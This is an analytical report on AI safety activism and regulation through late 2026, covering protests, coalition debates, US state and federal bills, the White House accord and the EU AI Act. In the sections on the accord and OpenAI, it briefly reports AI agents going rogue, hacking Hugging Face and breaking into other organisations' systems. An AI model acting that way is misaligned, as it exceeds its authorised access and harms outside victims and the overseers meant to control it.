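PauseAI, an international group founded in 2023, campaigns to pause development of the most advanced AI. In February 2026 it organised a march in London with Pull the Plug, a new British group that wants citizens' assemblies to make binding decisions about AI. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* put peak attendance at about 300, while Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including the discussions afterwards. The march was the largest AI protest Britain had seen. A PauseAI protest the previous summer had attracted only a few dozen people.

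A broader message may have helped turnout grow from a few dozen to a few hundred. The speakers talked about corporate power and autonomous weapons as well as extinction, and marchers often mentioned data centres and water. Several marchers were writers or illustrators worried about their work. The growth is therefore poor evidence that more people were willing to march over extinction alone. A new organisation and several months of alarming news could also have brought people out, so the growth doesn't prove that a broad message works.

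PauseAI has achieved more with politicians than the size of its protests would suggest. In August 2025 its British branch released a letter in which 60 parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking a commitment on AI safety. But no government has adopted the pause it wants, and its protests are far too small to show a member of parliament that a seat is at risk. The London march drew fewer than one person for each of Britain's 650 constituencies.

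QuitGPT asks people to boycott ChatGPT and publicises donations to Trump from OpenAI's leadership. One person can start boycotting at home without waiting for a law, but a company will notice only if many paying customers leave. Humans First, a new American group, tries to bring people with other complaints about AI into the safety movement.

The groups must also worry about violence. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly written about extinction from AI and posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group over about two years. PauseAI condemned the attack. If anger makes people more likely to act, campaigners have a reason to encourage it, but they cannot control what every angry person does. Wasow's research on the 1960s suggests that violence by protesters can turn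 voters against their cause.

### The dispute over a broad coalition

Opponents of data centres have the members and local victories that AI safety groups lack, so some safety campaigners want to join them. Alex McCoy of Humans First told Transformer that the problems behind protests over jobs, surveillance, children and data centres share one cause, a small group of unaccountable investors and executives. He thinks Congress will legislate on AI with or without safety campaigners, and that the law will leave out their concerns if they stay out of politics.

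John Sherman, whose nonprofit warns the public about extinction from AI, thinks campaigners should reach that subject by "side roads", starting with the worries people already have. Campaigners like him can be awkward for established groups to employ. The Center for AI Safety parted with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him talking about burning down AI laboratories. He said he regretted the language.

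The coalition already exists in some places. William Lawrence's winning campaign in Michigan combined the two causes. IPPR's *Government risks ‘techlash’ unless it shows who benefits from AI* describes a British coalition that includes campaigns on extreme risks, copyright and children's safety.

80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?* makes a related argument for getting the public more involved. It claims that the US government could easily stop a race to build superintelligence if AI risk became the country's top priority, because only a few thousand people have the expertise and the necessary computers sit in enormous buildings at known locations. A determined government plausibly could stop the race, but this doesn't mean a public angry about AI would ask it to.

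#### Leicht's case against raising salience

Leicht argues in *Seductive Salience* that when an issue becomes prominent, politicians attach it to whatever they were already campaigning about. A politician who opposes corporations will describe AI as a corporate threat, and one who campaigns on the economy will blame AI for unemployment. He expects AI policy to then depend more on the state of the economy and the mood of the country than on what the technology does.

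According to Leicht, this matters most where a nearly right law can do more harm than good, as with rules for the most advanced models. A heavy-handed rule might lead companies to keep their best systems for internal use, where the public would have less influence over them. He would rather have experts, companies and lawmakers reach a compromise on such rules before the issue becomes prominent. For issues that will be prominent anyway, such as jobs, he advises advocates to prepare sensible proposals that politicians can adopt when they need them.

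Leicht accepts that broad coalitions are good at blocking proposals. Musicians, child-safety groups and people worried about extinction all opposed the federal plan to suspend state AI laws, and it failed. They did not have to agree on what the states should do instead. If three groups each make up 20% of voters, a bill they all dislike has 60% against it, but if each group then proposes its own law, none has more than 20% behind it.

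Leicht's main example of what goes wrong is the proposal by Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to halt construction of data centres, which he considers badly designed and almost certain to fail. Even if it passed, developers could keep training models in existing data centres, or perhaps build new ones abroad. Supporters can answer that fewer new computers would slow the development of more powerful models, which is more than Congress has done so far. But the bill would affect a data centre for hospital records in much the same way as one for the most dangerous AI system, unless it were written to distinguish between them.

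#### What the disagreement turns on

Leicht's plan needs companies to be willing to compromise while few people are watching. But Culpepper's research on quiet politics suggests that business usually gets what it wants when the public isn't paying attention. Leicht replies that the fight over AI is unlike earlier fights with tobacco companies, because advocates of AI rules are well funded and already have access to lawmakers. He also warns companies that refusing to compromise now will bring them angrier voters and worse laws later.

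That warning is credible only if someone can rouse the voters. If a company believed every safety group would follow Leicht's advice and stay quiet, it would have less reason to make concessions. His approach may therefore work best when other campaigners ignore it. Leicht is uneasy that it delays the public's say, but defends it by arguing that voters can later judge what their representatives did.

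It may also be too late to keep AI safety out of public view. By autumn 2026, most Americans said they were following news of the companies' calls for a slowdown, and the president had signed an accord with their chief executives. Safety campaigners could still avoid making a bill's technical details a campaign issue.

Ng objects to the coalition because he thinks AI's critics are searching for whichever message will frighten people. He expects exaggerated fears to produce harmful laws, just as he believes exaggerated fears of nuclear power led countries to burn more coal and oil. He respects people who sincerely warn of extinction, though he disagrees with them. His argument has some force against campaigners who worry about extinction but talk about water use because that message tests better. If voters learn that the water claims are exaggerated, they may also stop believing the warnings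 about advanced models. Campaigners who worry about both don't have this problem.

Supporters of a coalition can point to laws that began as a response to one visible harm and later expanded. In Britain, the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had seen posts about suicide and self-harm on social media, helped build support for the Online Safety Act of 2023. In early 2026, after the chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people, including children, the government said it would extend the Act to AI chatbots. Extending a law that already has a regulator and public support is easier than passing a new one. But so far the extensions have dealt with content that hurts identifiable people, and do not require developers to show that they can control an advanced model.

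Companies can also try to satisfy the largest part of the coalition first. In early 2026 Anthropic promised to cover the extra energy costs its data centres create, and most of the big technology companies made similar promises. If the companies kept their word, residents who wanted lower bills would have good reason to leave the coalition. AI safety groups would then lose some of their most effective allies, even though no developer had changed how it tests its models.

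## How political pressure reaches AI developers

As of early December 2026, the American laws that most directly governed how companies build and release advanced AI models were state laws, and Congress had passed no such law. Developers had also changed their conduct without being legally required to, such as by signing a voluntary accord and asking for rules they had once opposed. Public opinion played some part in most of these changes, but other causes usually explain their timing better.

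### State laws and what they changed

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

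The leading developers had mostly published safety plans before the law required them, but a company that ignores its plan now breaks the law. Compulsory incident reports are a bigger change, though the law's definition of a critical incident mostly involves death, injury or catastrophic risk. An attack on another company's computers that hurts nobody might not count.

New York's RAISE Act, which Alex Bores wrote, will apply to developers from 1 January 2027 and will require them to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois will require independent safety audits from 2028.

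The California and New York laws are both weaker than their sponsors first wanted. In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after legislators agreed to drop the ban and cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million.

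Polls found large majorities for AI regulation throughout this period, so public opinion can't explain why the weaker versions became law and the stricter ones did not. Public support probably made the bills safe to vote for, but their requirements depended more on a few sponsors, the two governors and the companies that lobbied them.

| Measure | What it asks of developers | Position in early December 2026 |
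|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety plan, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | No general duty to hire auditors; the state will approve and register them | Signed in September 2026; register due by 2029 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety plan, report incidents within 72 hours | Binding from January 2027 |
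| Illinois, frontier AI law | Independent safety audits | Audits from 2028 |
| Utah, HB 286 | Publish safety and child protection plans, report incidents within 15 days | Failed in 2026; its author plans to try again |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Publish a risk plan, report incidents, submit to outside review | In a House committee, with a rewrite under way |
| White House accord | Internal controls, outside audits, board oversight | Voluntary; first deadline 31 December 2026 |

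### Federal attempts to remove state laws

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Republican senators Josh Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and Ron Johnson had joined together to oppose the ban, according to Fox News' *State-level AI rules survive — for now — as Senate sinks moratorium*. House Republicans later considered reviving it in that year's defence bill, but backed away.

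The 99 to 1 margin exaggerates how strongly senators felt. Ted Cruz, who had championed the ban, voted to remove it once he had clearly lost. Senators also had reasons to oppose the ban that had little to do with polls. Governors and state attorneys general wanted to keep their own powers, and Blackburn represents Tennessee, where the music industry had won a state law against AI copies of singers' voices. The vote is therefore weak evidence of the general public's influence.

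President Trump then tried to achieve much the same result without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. According to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026), Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that an executive order can't block states. The order could not override state laws by itself, but a state may still give way to avoid a lawsuit or the loss of federal money.

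#### Colorado and Utah

In 2024, Colorado passed an AI law mainly to prevent discrimination by systems that help make decisions such as hiring and lending. xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mostly on notifying people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new law removed many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

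The lawsuits probably added to the pressure, but they weren't the only cause. Polis had expressed doubts when he signed the original law, and Colorado had postponed it in August 2025, months before the executive order. There is no sign that voters asked for the retreat.

Utah's HB 286 was closer to the laws of California and New York. It cleared a House committee without dissent, but in February 2026 the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died there. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill's Republican author, Doug Fiefia, then beat a sitting state senator in a June primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. Voters may have chosen him for other reasons, but the bill did not stop him from winning the Republican primary.

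State officials sometimes resist industry pressure. After Connecticut's legislature passed a broad AI bill in 2026, the governor signed it even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, had asked him to veto it.

### The FRONTIER Act and the price of uniform rules

State AI laws give developers a reason to support a federal law that would preempt, or override, them. If no state regulated AI, developers could oppose every federal bill. With several states acting, they face different duties in different places if Congress passes nothing. Andy Jung of the advocacy group TechFreedom said that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026).

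In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed such an exchange. Their draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. In return, the largest developers would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) put the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation per day. The auditing duties would have expired with the ban unless Congress renewed them.

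Two technology trade groups supported the draft act. The labour federation AFL-CIO and the watchdog Public Citizen were among the critics of its treatment of state laws, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states also opposed the draft's freeze on state laws.

Obernolte and Trahan split up the draft and introduced its main safety provisions on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. The Act would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring. It would also bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the state laws on advanced AI.

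Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan published an outline that turns this clause into "floor preemption". A federal floor replaces weaker state rules and leaves stricter ones in place. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were ten days, New York's 72-hour deadline would stay in force, but a state's 15-day deadline would not. Other comparisons are harder. If a state required fewer audits than the federal law but imposed much larger fines, somebody would have to decide which law protects people more.

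A floor also gives companies less of what they wanted from the exchange, because they would have to meet the federal rules everywhere and stricter ones in some states. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, said the real question is whether the country has a harmonised national approach. If companies value that more than anything else in the bill, Trahan's change could lose her the Republican votes she needs in the Senate.

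The election probably made the rewrite possible. Before it, a bill needed Republican support to pass the House, but from January Democrats will be able to pass one there without it. Voters may therefore have strengthened the bill even if most of them chose candidates for other reasons. State lawmakers and advocacy groups had been demanding the change since June, which better explains why Trahan chose to rewrite this clause.

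By early December Trahan had not released the full text and Obernolte had not agreed to her changes. According to Lau and colleagues, the new version would add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. In September Obernolte had said a combined AI bill might be ready for a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On 1 December Fiefia, Schruers and EPIC's director, Alan Butler, discussed preemption on a panel, and none of them predicted a comprehensive federal law would pass within a year (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

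### Voluntary rules that head off a law

A company can respond to the threat of a law by doing part of what the law would require. The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett worked out when this is profitable in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). They argue that people who want a law must spend time and money to get one, so companies need only improve their conduct until the remaining benefit of a law is no longer worth that time and money.

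Suppose campaigners value a strict AI law at $100 million. A campaign for it costs $30 million and has a 50% chance of success, so they go ahead because the expected benefit is $50 million. The law would cost AI companies $80 million, so their expected loss is $40 million.

Now suppose the companies first adopt safety measures that campaigners value at $45 million. The law would add only $55 million in benefits, and a 50% chance of that is worth $27.5 million, which is less than the campaign costs, so the campaigners give up. If the measures cost $20 million, the companies save $20 million on average. The campaigners also do better, because they get $45 million in benefits without a campaign instead of an expected $20 million after paying for one.

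Companies have to offer more when people can organise more easily. To prevent a campaign that cost only $10 million, they would have to offer measures worth at least $80 million to the campaigners. If a campaign cost more than $50 million, nobody would start one, and companies would not need to offer anything. Public anger can therefore improve companies' conduct without producing a law, if it makes a campaign cheaper or more likely to succeed.

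Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett tested the theory on toxic chemical releases in the United States. Releases fell faster in states with more members of conservation groups, as they would if companies feared regulation there. Those states may have differed in other ways, such as how much local customers cared about pollution.

The example assumes that companies keep their promises after the campaign ends. A factory that has installed cleaner equipment will probably keep using it, but an AI developer can cancel an audit or cut a safety team at any time. Campaigners would then have to start again, perhaps after their supporters had lost interest. Each company would also prefer that its rivals pay for the measures that prevent a law, so an industry may offer less than the threat of regulation would justify.

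### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's new term for AI. The companies agreed to four layers of checks, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

- Internal controls to monitor models during training and use, and to keep them from hacking or accessing other systems in unintended ways.
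- An internal team to check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- An independent committee of the board of directors to receive the reports and oversee repairs.

The accord does not include a government-appointed auditor or a common way of testing models, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies therefore choose their own auditors, who could use very different tests. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but there is no penalty for breaking it.

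At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have board committees review compliance by the January date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Outsiders will be able to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but may not learn what the auditor found.

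The accord could have some legal force through existing law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, which may include a company that promises an audit and doesn't carry it out. The FTC has already opened an investigation into several AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices (Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026)). But a promise to "aim" for something is hard to break, and the FTC's chairman also helps lead the president's AI task force.

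#### Whether the public caused it

The accord fits the theory of self-regulation in some respects. The companies signed it five weeks before an election that Democrats were likely to win, and its terms overlap with those of the FRONTIER Act. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the accord leaves legislation for later, suggesting only that turning these steps into law may make sense "over time". Lawmakers who oppose a bill can now argue that companies already do what it would require.

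Trump had promised light regulation and could veto a strict bill, so there was little immediate threat of a federal law. State laws were a more credible threat, but the accord did not prevent them.

The summer's security incidents better explain the accord's content. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, Anthropic had disclosed four cases of its models breaking into other organisations' systems, and Meta had reported an incident of its own. The accord's promise to prevent unintended hacking is a direct response to these events. Voters had wanted more regulation for years without getting such a promise.

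The companies also had a reason to act together. Safety checks cost money and can delay a release, so each company is more willing to accept them if its rivals do too. Such cooperation is legally risky, since plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits accusing companies of coordinating to slow AI development.

Public opinion may still have affected the timing. Trump had an obvious reason to show voters before the election that he was doing something about AI, and a voluntary accord let him do so without abandoning his opposition to regulation. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that his vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. This evidence does not show why the companies signed.

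### OpenAI's request for binding rules

OpenAI's position changed several weeks before the accord. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On 9 September it called for mandatory national rules based on what a model can do, covering testing, independent assessments, cybersecurity and incident reports. OpenAI also said it would support state legislation until Congress acted.

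A company that expects to be regulated anyway may ask for regulation so that it can help write the rules. Uniform federal rules would also suit a company that faces a growing number of state laws, and rules that apply to rivals stop them from gaining an advantage by skipping tests.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep competitors out. OpenAI proposed limiting mandatory federal safety rules to a small group of well-funded laboratories and exempting start-ups and researchers, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026). This would spare small companies the immediate cost, but a start-up that grew into a serious rival would face the same rules.

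OpenAI's request to Congress carried little risk. The company asked lawmakers to act before they adjourned in December, but it did not name a bill, and few people expected one to pass in time. Its support for four California bills was more specific, but those bills would not have restricted it much either. SB 813 and AB 1405 set up a system to approve and register auditors, and SB 813 does not itself require developers to hire them. AB 1864 mainly concerns companies that make synthetic DNA. Only SB 1119, which covers child safety on companion chatbots, would directly require some AI companies to undergo audits. Newsom signed the two auditing bills on the same day that OpenAI announced its support.

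OpenAI said it had reconsidered some bills because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. It asked for mandatory national AI safety rules after its own agents had gone rogue, and just after Reuters revealed more of their activity on outside websites. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reports that the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public. The planned sale gave it another reason to look responsible.

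Public support for regulation barely rose in 2026, while OpenAI went from opposing a state law to asking for a stronger one, so a shift in public opinion cannot easily explain the company's change. But public opinion may still have played a part if the incidents made executives fear that another one would lead people who already supported regulation to vote on the issue. To separate this effect from the incidents' direct influence on OpenAI, researchers would need internal documents showing what its managers discussed at the time.

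### Employees, customers and investors

People can also put pressure on a company directly. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, studied 43 cases in which individuals, employees, campaigners or regulators made demands of organisations that develop, use or govern AI. They traced each case through news reports, official statements and legal documents, and grouped the organisations' responses into six kinds:

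- Denying responsibility, for example by blaming a customer or the AI system itself.
- Denying or playing down the harm.
- Restricting who can complain, or where.
- Defending the system as the best choice.
- Withholding information.
- Making small concessions or delaying larger ones.

The study covers only publicly visible disputes, chosen for variety, so it cannot show how often each response occurs or how often protest succeeds. It is more useful for comparing cases. Protesters did best when they could trace a clear harm to a particular organisation, when that organisation had an easy alternative, and when someone could enforce the result. Publicity and a broad coalition helped, but could not make up for the absence of these conditions.

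In 2020, British students forced the government to withdraw an algorithm that had assigned their A-level exam grades. The harm was immediate, it was clear who was responsible, and schools could supply teachers' grades instead. The 2023 open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful models attracted enormous attention but did not lead to a pause. The harm it warned of was in the future, and its demand threatened the industry's main business.

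The Hugging Face attack changed the first of these conditions, because it had a known victim and OpenAI's agents were responsible. If Pi and colleagues are right, specific safeguards against unauthorised hacking should therefore be easier to win than a general pause. The accord that followed in September fits that prediction, though the researchers did not test it and finished their study before the attack.

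#### Staff protests

Protests by Google's employees have had mixed results. In 2018 thousands of them protested against Project Maven, in which Google helped the US military analyse drone footage, and the company let the contract end. Employees later protested against Project Nimbus, which supplies cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. That contract prevents Google from withdrawing its services, and the protests failed. A company that has faced one protest can therefore write later contracts to withstand others.

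Staff at an AI developer have some advantages over ordinary citizens in influencing it. They know what the company is doing, they are costly to replace, and a rival may be eager to hire them. OpenAI employees helped persuade Greg Brockman to stop funding Leading the Future. Staff did not need wide public support to have an effect in any of these cases, though bad publicity may have given them more leverage. Most of them acted on their own view of the company's work, so their success is weak evidence that developers respond to the public.

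#### Customers and users

If a boycott such as QuitGPT led 100,000 people to cancel a $20 monthly subscription, the company would lose $24 million a year. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, that is about 0.1%. The boycott could still do damage by attracting news coverage or worrying a few large business customers, but its organisers would have to show that this happened. A price rise or a better rival product can also cause a sudden fall in subscriptions.

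Harm to identifiable users has had clearer effects. Families sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, over harm to teenagers. The company restricted minors' access to its chats after media scrutiny and pressure from regulators, before a court had resolved any of the individual cases. Public anger and the prospect of paying damages probably both mattered, and the company could limit minors' access without giving up its adult customers.

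Legal enforcement can matter more than publicity. Writers who sued Anthropic over pirated books won compensation, and the company agreed to destroy the copies. Several European regulators fined the facial recognition company Clearview AI, but it has largely avoided paying because it has no office or assets in the EU. Pi and colleagues argue that the outcomes differed mainly because the writers had access to a court that could enforce the result.

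#### Warnings to investors

Publicly traded American companies must tell investors about serious risks to their business. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, warned in 2018 that controversial AI products could damage its brand. In an October 2025 filing, it added community opposition and local moratoriums to the risks facing its infrastructure plans. Companies also use such warnings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings do not prove that managers have changed anything.

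The 2025 warning is about construction, where opponents have delayed projects and cost companies money. Public demand for safer models would matter to investors mainly if it led to a law, a lawsuit or lost customers. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public in September, and investors' questions could make their boards more cautious about safety incidents. But investors could also press the companies to release models faster.

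### The European comparison

The European Union began work on regulating AI developers before the issue mattered much politically. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, and the Act became law in 2024. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document their models and publish summaries of their training data. Those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce severe risks. The Act applies to American companies that offer their models in Europe, and allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

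Most of the leading American developers also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice on these duties. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Unlike the White House accord, the code helps companies show that they comply with an existing law. A company that rejects it must still meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

In 2026 the EU postponed a different part of the Act, the rules for high-risk uses of AI such as hiring and credit scoring. These rules were due to apply in August 2026 but will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI that is part of certain regulated products.

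There is little sign that European voters wanted the delay. The technical standards companies would need to comply were late, and executives of more than 40 European companies had asked in July 2025 for a two-year pause. European leaders also worried about falling behind the United States and China. The details drew little public attention, and Culpepper found that business usually gets its way under those conditions.

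The delay shows that companies can still influence a law after it passes. But the rules for general-purpose models remained in place, so OpenAI and Google have binding safety duties in Europe that Congress has not imposed on them.
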